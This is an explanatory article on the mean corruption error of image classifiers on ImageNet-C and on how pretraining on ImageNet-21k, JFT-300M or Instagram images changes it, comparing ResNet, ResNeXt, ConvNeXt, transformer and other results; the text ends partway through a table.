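# Large supervised and weakly supervised pretraining datasets and robustness to image corruptions

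## What are mean corruption error and the large pretraining datasets?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Its corruption robustness is how well it keeps its accuracy when noise, blur, bad weather or compression degrades the picture. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and they are less accurate on degraded pictures even when a person can still easily recognize what the picture shows. ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly labels about 76% of clean test photographs but only 39.2% of corrupted ones, according to *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020).

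One possible remedy is more training data. The usual training set, ImageNet-1k (also known as ILSVRC-2012), has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images for testing. Researchers have pretrained networks on datasets between eleven and more than two thousand times the size of this training set, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1k. To measure how this affects accuracy on degraded images, they mostly use ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the validation images, and its summary score, the mean corruption error (mCE).

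### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Two families of networks recur in this research. Residual convolutional networks pass small learned filters over the image in many layers, with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output. ResNet is the basic design, ResNeXt divides the filters into parallel groups, and BiT is a set of enlarged ResNets. Vision transformers (ViT) cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and combine information across patches through attention, which computes how much each patch should influence every other.

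In both families, the last layer is an output layer, which turns the features extracted by the earlier layers into one score per class. A network pretrained on a collection with 18,291 classes therefore needs 18,291 outputs. During pretraining, the computer runs batches of pictures through the network, compares the scores with the labels, and shifts each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in the direction that reduces the error.

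After pretraining, researchers replace the output layer with a new one that has 1,000 outputs, because the pretraining classes differ from those of ImageNet-1k. They then train the network on ImageNet-1k, normally updating all the layers. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, is usually lower than in training from scratch. Anything the network retains from the pretraining dataset is in the layers below the new output layer.

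Those layers are useful before any fine-tuning. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) pretrained a ResNeXt-101 on Instagram pictures, froze it, and trained only a new output layer on ImageNet-1k. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on the unaltered validation images, was 83.3%. Fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 84.2%.

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) turned the procedure into a fixed recipe in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, which many later robustness studies reuse. They pretrained the same networks on three datasets and named the resulting models by dataset size: BiT-S on ImageNet-1k, BiT-M on ImageNet-21k and BiT-L on JFT-300M. Longer names include the architecture and the fine-tuning dataset. For example, BiT-M-R152x4-1k in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) is a ResNet with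 152 layers and four times the usual width, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. With R152x4, the largest network, clean accuracy rose from 81.3% for BiT-S to 85.4% for BiT-M and 87.5% for BiT-L.

BiT replaces batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals using statistics of the current batch of pictures, with group normalization, which needs no such statistics. A BiT-M network therefore differs from an ordinary ResNet in more than its training data, so BiT-S is the fairer baseline. BiT-S and BiT-M still differ in training length as well as data. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained each for 90 passes over its own dataset, so BiT-M received about eleven times as many weight updates.

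Papers also use "fine-tuning" for very different amounts of training. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) follows the BiT rule, which starts the new output layer at zero and trains for 20,000 steps of 512 images, or about eight passes over ImageNet-1k. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on JFT-300M for 4 million steps of 32 images, or about 100 passes. Their initial learning rate was 0.001, compared with 0.05 for training from scratch.

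### ImageNet-21k, JFT-300M and the Instagram images

| Collection | Images | Classes | Source of the labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | 1,000 | Human annotators | Public |
| ImageNet-21k | 14.2 million | 21,841 | Human annotators | Public |
| JFT-300M | About 300 million | 18,291 | An algorithm using web signals | Internal to Google |
| Instagram, released models | 940 million | About 1,500 hashtags | Instagram users | Image list unpublished; models public |
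| Instagram, largest run | 3.5 billion | About 17,000 hashtags | Instagram users | Image list unpublished |

ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet collection, from which the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k were selected. Its class names come from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Ben-Baruch and colleagues, 2021) describes inconsistent labelling as the dataset's main defect. Each picture has a single label, which may sit at any level of the hierarchy, so one photograph of a cow may be labelled "cow" and another "animal". Class sizes also vary, from fewer than ten pictures to thousands. Ridnik and colleagues removed every class with fewer than 500 pictures, which eliminated about half the classes but only 13% of the images. Some robustness studies use their cleaned version, ImageNet-21K-P, as a separate pretraining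 set.

JFT-300M is about twenty times larger, and no person checked its labels individually. According to Sun and colleagues, an algorithm assigned the labels by combining raw web signals, links between pages and user feedback. It began with more than a billion image-label pairs and kept 375 million labels for 300 million images. They estimate that about 20% of these labels are wrong. A typical error is labelling tortoise-shell glasses as "tortoise". They could not estimate how many correct labels are missing, because nobody has labelled the pictures exhaustively. The categories also vary widely in size. There are more than 2 million pictures of flowers but 131 of train conductors, and about 2,000 categories have fewer than 20 pictures each. Researchers outside Google cannot inspect the collection, so they depend on results and models that Google publishes.

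Mahajan and colleagues, then at Facebook, introduced hashtag pretraining on billions of images. They chose a list of hashtags, downloaded public Instagram pictures carrying at least one of them, and used WordNet to merge synonyms, so that #brownbear and #ursusarctos count as one class. They trained the network to predict each picture's hashtags, dividing the target probability equally when a picture had several. Because a few hashtags are extremely common, they sampled the rarer ones more often than they occur on Instagram, which improved later accuracy on ImageNet by 5 to 6 percentage points over natural sampling.

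People often confuse the size of the Instagram collection because the 2018 paper describes several. The largest has 3.5 billion images and about 17,000 hashtags drawn from WordNet nouns. Another has 940 million images and about 1,500 hashtags, all chosen to match the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. The paper's best clean accuracy, 85.4%, came from the set of 940 million. Facebook Research's *WSL Images* lists four publicly downloadable ResNeXt-101 networks, with 88 million to 829 million weights, all pretrained on that same set and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. WSL stands for weakly supervised learning, and the licence permits only non-commercial use.

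*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) describes the WSL models as trained on about a billion images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) gives 3.5 billion for its ResNeXt-101. If that network is one of the four public WSL models, the 3.5 billion figure is almost four times too high.

The choice of hashtags matters as well as the number of images. With about a billion images in each case, Mahajan and colleagues found that pretraining on the 1,500 matched hashtags gave higher accuracy on ImageNet-1k than pretraining on the broader lists. On a harder test with 9,000 ImageNet classes, the broader lists did better. Part of the WSL models' clean accuracy thus comes from a pretraining task designed to resemble the final one. Comparing these models with ones pretrained on JFT-300M or ImageNet-21k therefore varies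 both the amount of data and how closely the pretraining classes match the final ones.

Hashtag supervision is "weak" because people don't write hashtags to teach a classifier. They may tag a picture with something that is not visible in it, or leave out something that is. Full supervision, in which annotators label pictures for training, gives a cleaner signal but costs much more per image. Self-supervised training learns from the pictures alone, without labels. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) places hashtags between full supervision and self-supervision, as a noisy but meaningful signal that is easy to collect in bulk. The automatic labels of JFT-300M are weak in the same sense.

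Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of such noise by replacing some hashtags with random ones before pretraining. Replacing 10% reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, and replacing 25% reduced it by around 2%. This is good evidence that scale can offset random errors. It is weaker evidence about real errors, which a network can learn because they often follow a pattern, as with the tortoise-shell glasses.

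Very large datasets may also contain the test images, which matters for ImageNet-C because its images are altered copies of the ImageNet validation set. Mahajan and colleagues found duplicates of 150 of the 50,000 validation images (0.3%) in their Instagram data. For JFT-300M they quote an overlap of 890 images (1.78%). Sun and colleagues also report 890, but apparently as the overlap between the validation images and ImageNet's own training set, so one of the two descriptions is probably mistaken. The effect on clean accuracy seems small, since Sun and colleagues saw no significant change after removing near-duplicates from their test sets. Kolesnikov and colleagues deleted the test images from JFT-300M before training BiT-L.

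### ImageNet-C and its error scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by running image-editing code over the ImageNet validation images. The code produces 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
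- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of the corruption types imitate flaws in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and motion blur comes from a moving camera. Each type has five levels of severity, making 75 conditions. With 50,000 images per condition, there are 3.75 million test images in total. Where possible, the code also varies the corruption between images, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern.

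Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Their rules allow any additional training data, so a network pretrained on a billion photographs is compared directly with one trained on ImageNet-1k alone. All 15 corruptions are synthetic, meaning that a program edits an existing picture. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish these from natural distribution shifts, where the test pictures are unedited but were collected differently. They found that robustness to synthetic changes often does not carry over to natural ones.

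Some corruptions do far more damage than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error by that of AlexNet, the convolutional network of 2012 that serves as their baseline. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the share of images that network $f$ mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) for that type is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

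and the mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

Authors multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower is better, and a network worse than AlexNet scores above 100. An mCE of 50 means that the network makes half as many errors as AlexNet, on average over the corruption types, not that it mislabels half the images.

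A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any picture, clean or corrupted. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error first, so that only the rise in error counts:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

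The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 types.

An invented example with two corruptions shows what the division does. Suppose that the error rates, averaged over the five severities, are as follows.

| | Clean error | Error under noise | Error under brightness | Plain average of the two | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 100 | 100 |
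| Network A | 20% | 45% | 35% | 40% | 60 | 100 |
| Network B | 20% | 54% | 27% | 40.5% | 57 | 69 |

For network A the corruption errors are 45/90 = 50% and 35/50 = 70%, with a mean of 60%. For network B they are 54/90 = 60% and 27/50 = 54%, with a mean of 57%. Network A makes slightly fewer errors overall, but network B has the better mCE because AlexNet's error rate is lower under brightness, so each point of error there is divided by 50 instead of 90 and counts for more.

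The relative score exaggerates the difference. AlexNet's error rises by 50 points under noise but by only 10 under brightness. Network A's rises of 25 and 15 points are 50% and 150% of AlexNet's, which average to 100%. Network B's rises of 34 and 7 points are 68% and 70% of AlexNet's, which average to 69%.

The mCE weights corruptions unevenly. AlexNet's average error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under brightness, so a point of error under brightness changes the mCE about 1.6 times as much as a point under Gaussian noise. The relative mCE first subtracts clean error, which is 43.5% for AlexNet, and this raises the ratio to about 3.5. A network that handles mild changes in lighting or compression badly can therefore have a poor relative mCE even if it handles heavy noise well.

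The two scores can also rank networks differently. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is much better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0 is slightly worse. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on corrupted pictures, but its error rate rises further from its clean level. Relative mCE does not show whether a network does better on corrupted pictures than is normal for its clean accuracy. Effective robustness measures this by comparing the network with a trend line through standard models.

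### Comparing figures from different papers

Many researchers leave out the division by AlexNet's error. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports plain average accuracy on ImageNet-C, for consistency with its other test sets. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) also averages accuracy over corruption types and severities. Higher is better on this scale. ResNet-50, for example, has an average accuracy of 39.2%, which is an average error of 60.8%, but its mCE is 76.7.

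Multiplying an mCE by 0.79 gives approximately the plain average error when both cover the 15 standard corruption types at all five severities, because AlexNet's average error over those types is 78.9%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* lists both scores for six networks, and the rule fits them to within half a percentage point, but all six were trained only on ImageNet-1k. The rule would be less accurate for a network whose gains over AlexNet are concentrated in a few types of corruption.

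Studies also differ in which corruptions they test. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a method without using the test corruptions. Some researchers include these in the benchmark. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses 19 types, which makes 95 conditions instead of 75, and tests on random samples of 100,000 images. Taori and colleagues use 38 corruptions, some from other sources.

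Going from 75 to 95 conditions may change the average error only slightly. For AlexNet, it falls from 78.9% to 78.1%. Restricting the severity can have a larger effect. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only level 5, the most severe, as is common in research on networks that adapt during testing. Accuracy at level 5 is normally well below the five-level average for the same network, and neither the mCE formula nor the rough conversion can correct for the difference.

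## How much does mean corruption error fall after ImageNet-21k or Instagram pretraining?

In most published comparisons that keep the architecture and the test fixed, pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowers mean corruption error (mCE) by 3 to 12 points. Pretraining on Instagram hashtags lowered it by 15 points in a matched pair of ResNeXt-101 networks, which means about 12 percentage points less error on corrupted images. However, most of these comparisons also change the training recipe, and data augmentation without extra photographs has produced larger drops on the same networks.

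### Instagram pretraining of ResNeXt-101

Orhan tested the four WSL models on ImageNet-C in 2019. The smallest, 32x8d (32 parallel groups of filters, each with a width of 8), has the same architecture as a public ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet-1k. The other three are wider, and Orhan had no versions of them trained without Instagram data.

| ResNeXt-101 version | Training data | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
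|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32x8d | ImageNet-1k | 79.3% | 66.6 | 91.1 |
| 32x8d WSL | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 82.2% | 51.7 | 65.6 |
| 32x16d WSL | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 48.8 | 65.0 |
| 32x32d WSL | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 85.1% | 47.0 | 63.8 |
| 32x48d WSL | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 85.4% | 45.7 | 61.8 |

In the matched pair, the mCE fell by 14.9 points, or 22%. By the rough conversion, the error rate on corrupted images fell from about 53% to 41%, while clean error fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The relative mCE fell by 28%, so the pretrained network also loses less accuracy when images are corrupted.

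Widening the network lowered the mCE by another 6.0 points. Much of that drop came from higher accuracy overall, since clean error fell by 3.2 percentage points and error on corrupted images fell by about 4.7.

These scores were much better than the best earlier mCE that Orhan lists, which is 60.4 for a ResNet-200 trained on images with patches of added noise. The WSL models also gave steadier predictions on ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. Its main score, the mean flip rate, measures how often the predicted class changes between frames, relative to AlexNet. The mean flip rate fell from 46.1 to 38.8 in the matched pair.

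Orhan attributes the whole difference between the two models to the training data, but the amount of training also differed. One pass over 940 million Instagram images is equivalent to more than 700 passes over ImageNet-1k, so comparing the models cannot separate the benefits of more varied pictures from those of longer training.

### ImageNet-21k pretraining of ResNet-50

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of making classifiers more robust, including pretraining. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.8, a drop of 10.9 points or 14%, and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. A ResNeXt-101 with more than three times as many weights, trained only on ImageNet-1k, had about the same mCE (66.7).

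Hendrycks and colleagues write that they tuned an ImageNet-21k model from Kolesnikov and colleagues, whose BiT networks use group normalization and a different training recipe. If the pretrained ResNet-50 is one of these networks, part of the drop could come from those changes rather than from the pretraining data.

### Differences between corruption types

The same study reports the error for each of the 15 corruption types as a percentage of AlexNet's error. In the table, "Augmented" means trained with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix, without extra photographs.

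| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50, augmented | ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-101, Instagram | ResNeXt-101, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 61 | 46 | 68 | 49 | 36 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 64 | 45 | 69 | 50 | 35 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 63 | 44 | 71 | 51 | 34 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 69 | 50 | 65 | 53 | 43 |
| Glass blur | 89 | 84 | 64 | 79 | 72 | 55 |
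| Motion blur | 78 | 68 | 50 | 66 | 55 | 42 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 74 | 61 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
| Snow | 78 | 69 | 58 | 69 | 53 | 48 |
| Frost | 75 | 71 | 57 | 66 | 51 | 48 |
| Fog | 66 | 61 | 54 | 60 | 42 | 47 |
| Brightness | 57 | 53 | 52 | 50 | 37 | 43 |
| Contrast | 71 | 53 | 48 | 66 | 41 | 39 |
| Elastic | 85 | 81 | 71 | 74 | 67 | 59 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 54 | 43 | 61 | 40 | 34 |
| JPEG | 77 | 63 | 61 | 64 | 51 | 50 |
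| **mCE** | **76.7** | **65.8** | **53.6** | **66.7** | **51.7** | **44.5** |
| **Clean error** | **23.9%** | **22.4%** | **24.2%** | **20.7%** | **17.8%** | **20.1%** |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduced ResNet-50's corruption error most for pixelation, by 23 points, and for the three kinds of noise, by 18 to 20. The error also fell a lot for contrast and JPEG compression, but by only 5 points for glass blur and fog, and 4 for elastic distortion, frost and brightness. The gains differ even more in plain error rates, which fell by about 17 percentage points for Gaussian noise and about 2 for brightness.

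Averaging the drops within each group of corruptions shows how the Instagram results differ.

| Group | ImageNet-21k on ResNet-50 | Instagram on ResNeXt-101 | Augmentation on ResNet-50 | Augmentation on ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 19.0 | 19.3 | 36.7 | 34.3 |
| Blur | 6.8 | 9.5 | 24.3 | 21.5 |
| Weather | 5.5 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| Digital | 14.8 | 16.5 | 21.8 | 20.8 |

ImageNet-21k and Instagram pretraining reduced error by almost the same amount under noise and by similar amounts under digital corruptions. They differed mainly on weather corruptions, where Instagram pretraining reduced error nearly three times as much. This group accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two overall drops. Instagram may contain more photographs taken in fog, snow or unusual light than ImageNet-21k, but outsiders cannot check this because the image list is unpublished. The two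 networks also differ in size and design, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

Error on glass blur and elastic distortion fell only slightly after either kind of pretraining. Both corruptions move small parts of the picture out of place, whereas noise and pixelation leave the outlines of objects roughly where they were. This could explain the small gains, but not why ImageNet-21k pretraining also did little to reduce error on frost and brightness.

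Simulated blur is a reasonable guide to real blur here, although ImageNet-21k pretraining helps somewhat less on real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry Flickr photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes. Pretraining reduced ResNet-50's error from 58.7% to 54.8% on these photographs and from an average of 65% to 59% on the four simulated blurs.

### Augmentation without extra data

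Data augmentation randomly alters training pictures so that the network learns from many versions of each one. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which passes every training picture through a second network that normally compresses or enlarges images. DeepAugment disturbs that network before each pass, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign, so the output is distorted but still shows the same object. The researchers made one distorted copy of ImageNet-1k with each of two such networks and trained on both copies and the originals. AugMix, an earlier method, combines simple operations such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colour levels. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

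Together, the two augmentation methods lowered the mCE of ResNet-50 by 23.1 points, more than twice as much as ImageNet-21k pretraining did. The augmented network had a lower error than the pretrained one on all 15 corruption types. On ResNeXt-101, augmentation lowered the mCE by 22.2 points, compared with 15.0 for Instagram pretraining, which did better only on fog and brightness. The augmented ResNeXt-101 had a slightly lower mCE (44.5) than the largest WSL model (45.7), which has about nine times as many weights.

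Pretraining is clearly better than augmentation on clean pictures. Instagram pretraining reduced the clean error of ResNeXt-101 from 20.7% to 17.8%, while augmentation reduced it only to 20.1%. On ResNet-50, augmentation slightly increased clean error. A user whose pictures are mostly clean might still prefer the pretrained network. The two approaches can also be combined, although Hendrycks and colleagues did not report results for a network with both.

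AugMix alone gave ResNet-50 nearly the same scores as ImageNet-21k pretraining, with an mCE of 65.3 versus 65.8 and a clean error of 22.5% versus 22.4%. The two differed more on individual corruptions, with AugMix having lower error on motion blur (59 versus 68) but higher error on Gaussian noise (67 versus 61).

Noise is also the easiest group of corruptions to improve directly. When Hendrycks and colleagues added speckle noise to the training images, ResNet-50's corruption error for shot noise fell from 82 to 47, but its error for motion blur barely changed. A large gain under noise is therefore weak evidence of general robustness to corruption.

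### ConvNeXt, Swin, ConvFormer and CAFormer

Newer networks start from a much lower mCE than ResNet-50, partly because their usual training recipes already include strong augmentation. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) has the largest set of matched pairs, with scores for four families of networks. ConvNeXt is a modernized convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. The paper introduces the other two families. ConvFormer uses only convolutions, and CAFormer uses convolutions in its first two stages and attention in its last two.

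The scores below are mean corruption errors (mCEs) without and with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The resolution is the width and height, in pixels, of the network's input images.

| Network | Weights (millions) | mCE at 224 pixels | Drop | mCE at 384 pixels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 53.2 → 52.3 | 0.9 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 51.2 → 45.6 | 5.6 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 46.8 → 41.9 | 4.9 | 48.6 → 43.1 | 5.5 |
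| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 46.6 → 38.3 | 8.3 | 46.8 → 40.2 | 6.6 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 54.4 → 42.0 | 12.4 | 49.4 → 37.8 | 11.6 |
| ConvFormer-S18 | 27 | 51.7 → 47.5 | 4.2 | 51.0 → 47.2 | 3.8 |
| ConvFormer-S36 | 40 | 47.1 → 41.0 | 6.1 | 47.7 → 41.3 | 6.4 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | 57 | 46.5 → 38.4 | 8.1 | 48.4 → 39.0 | 9.4 |
| ConvFormer-B36 | 100 | 46.3 → 35.0 | 11.3 | 48.1 → 35.8 | 12.3 |
| CAFormer-S18 | 26 | 47.4 → 44.8 | 2.6 | 46.1 → 43.3 | 2.8 |
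| CAFormer-S36 | 39 | 44.7 → 38.5 | 6.2 | 42.7 → 36.8 | 5.9 |
| CAFormer-M36 | 56 | 42.6 → 35.2 | 7.4 | 41.7 → 33.9 | 7.8 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99 | 42.6 → 31.8 | 10.8 | 42.8 → 30.8 | 12.0 |

Pretraining lowered the mCE in every pair, by an average of 6.8 points at 224 pixels. In each family with several sizes, mCE fell least for the smallest network. It fell about four times as much for CAFormer-B36 as for CAFormer-S18.

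Yu and colleagues trained the baseline and pretrained networks differently. At 224 pixels, they trained the ConvFormer and CAFormer baselines for 300 passes over ImageNet-1k. The pretrained versions had 90 passes over ImageNet-21k and then 30 over ImageNet-1k, so they processed more than three times as many images. The baselines used Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of images, until the end of training. For the pretrained networks, Yu and colleagues switched both off during fine-tuning and kept a running average of the weights, which usually makes the final network more stable.

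The pairs at 384 pixels are better matched because the baseline also had 30 passes of fine-tuning at the higher resolution, with weight averaging and without Mixup or CutMix. The two versions of a network were still regularized, or kept from fitting the training pictures too closely, to different degrees. Since mean corruption error drops by similar amounts at 384 and 224 pixels, the differences in the last stage probably do not explain most of the gain.

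Resolution matters more when a comparison mixes 224 and 384 pixels. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, lists an mCE of 46.8 for ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-1k at 224 pixels. Its only score for ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k (which the paper calls ImageNet-22K) is 43.1, after fine-tuning at 384 pixels. The difference is 3.7 points, but the gain at equal resolution is 4.9 or 5.5, because the higher resolution worsens ConvNeXt-B's mCE even though it improves clean accuracy. Swin-B's mCE instead falls by 5.0 points from the change in resolution alone, so the same mixed comparison would exaggerate the benefit of pretraining, giving 16.6 points instead of about 12.

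### Fully attentional networks

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, designed fully attentional networks (FAN), which use attention to weigh the feature channels of an image as well as its patches. ImageNet-21k pretraining lowered the mCE of their largest network, FAN-L-Hybrid, from 43.0 to 35.8 and raised its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.5%. Fine-tuning at 384 pixels raised clean accuracy to 87.1% but left the mCE almost unchanged at 36.0. The paper's abstract reports 87.1% and 35.8 together, but the two figures come from different versions of the network.

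FAN-L-Hybrid's accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points under Gaussian noise and 9.7 under glass blur, almost the reverse of the pattern for ResNet-50, which gained about 17 and 4 points. The smaller FAN-B-Hybrid shows the same pattern as FAN-L-Hybrid, with gains of about 3 points under noise and 8.4 under glass blur.

A likely reason is that FAN-L-Hybrid had less room to improve under noise. Without pretraining, it already classified 70.1% of images with Gaussian noise correctly, compared with about 29% for ResNet-50. Its accuracy was lowest on glass blur, at 49.2%. If limited room to improve is the reason, the corruptions that pretraining protects against vary with how well the architecture and training recipe already handle them.

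An experiment by Zhou and colleagues on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, supports this explanation. They changed the training step by step:

| ViT-S version | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 77.9% | 63.5 |
| With the DeiT recipe | 79.3% | 57.1 |
| With the DeiT recipe and more layers | 79.9% | 56.2 |
| The same, with ImageNet-21k pretraining | 81.8% | 54.2 |
| The same, with distillation instead of pretraining | 81.3% | 54.0 |

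DeiT, a widely used recipe for training transformers on ImageNet-1k with strong augmentation, lowered the mCE of ViT-S by 6.4 points. ImageNet-21k pretraining lowered it by only 2.0 more. Knowledge distillation, in which a network also learns to imitate another trained network's outputs, gave almost the same improvement as pretraining without the extra dataset. However, ViT-S has only 22 million weights, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a larger transformer would have gained more from pretraining.

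### Weak baselines in the ARES benchmark

The largest reported drops come from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 models, including eight pairs with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. They report 100 minus the mCE, and subtracting their figures from 100 gives these scores:

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | Drop |
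|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% → 84.6% | 49.5 → 43.7 | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% → 85.8% | 46.8 → 40.4 | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% → 86.6% | 44.6 → 36.3 | 8.3 |
| Swin-S | 83.2% → 83.3% | 54.9 → 49.4 | 5.5 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% → 85.1% | 54.4 → 43.6 | 10.8 |
| ViT-S | 74.4% → 81.4% | 68.0 → 52.9 | 15.1 |
| ViT-B | 75.8% → 84.6% | 65.7 → 42.5 | 23.2 |
| ViT-L | 75.2% → 85.8% | 64.6 → 34.7 | 29.9 |

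The ConvNeXt and Swin results agree with those of Yu and colleagues, whose largest drop was 12.4 points, but the ViT drops range from 15.1 to 29.9 points. The ViT drops are probably larger mainly because the ViT models without pretraining are weak. Liu and colleagues collected most of their models from earlier work instead of training each pair with one recipe, and their ViT-L without pretraining has a clean accuracy of only 75.2%. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports 82.6% for a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-1k alone with a better recipe.

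Networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k with masked autoencoding (MAE) provide a fairer baseline in the same benchmark. MAE is a self-supervised method in which a network learns to fill in hidden patches of images before it trains with labels. Liu and colleagues' results give an mCE of 43.8 for ViT-L with MAE and 50.6 for ViT-B with MAE. Against these scores, the advantage of ImageNet-21k shrinks from 29.9 to 9.1 points for ViT-L and from 23.2 to 8.1 points for ViT-B. These smaller advantages are close to the drops for other large networks, but the comparison with MAE changes the pretraining method as well as the data.

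Small differences in mCE between studies mean little, because reported scores for the same model vary. ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet-1k has an mCE of 44.6 in Liu and colleagues' results and 46.6 in Yu and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues list both 53.2 and 54.8 for ConvNeXt-T, in different tables. The apparent 0.9-point improvement for ConvNeXt-T after ImageNet-21k pretraining could therefore be an artefact of the evaluation, but drops of 5 points or more are too large to explain this way.

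### The lowest scores

The lowest mCE in these comparisons is 30.8, for the pretrained CAFormer-B36 at 384 pixels. This corresponds to an error rate of roughly 24% on corrupted images, compared with 11.9% on clean ones. The result dates from 2022, so it may not be the current record.

Trained only on ImageNet-1k, CAFormer-B36 had an mCE of 42.6, lower than any of the four WSL models from 2019. The largest of those was pretrained on 940 million Instagram images and has more than eight times as many weights. Pretraining lowered CAFormer-B36's mCE by a further 11 to 12 points, so extra data still helped even with a better architecture and training recipe.

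## How do data size, model size and training length change the effect?

Large networks benefit far more than small ones from additional pretraining images. In the main published comparison, pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet-21k slightly lowered the smallest ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet-C but raised the largest ResNet's by eight percentage points. Longer training also lowers corruption error, but only if the pretraining dataset is large enough.

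### ResNets and vision transformers on three datasets

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested five BiT ResNets and five vision transformers (ViTs). Nearly all came in three versions, one trained only on ImageNet-1k, one first pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and one first pretrained on JFT-300M. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues trained the ViTs for *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the architecture. In a ViT's name, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

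The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C, including the four extra corruption types, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 46.1% (76.8%) | 53.0% (80.1%) | 51.3% (79.0%) |
| ResNet-152x4 | 54.5% (80.4%) | 65.3% (84.8%) | 73.4% (87.3%) |
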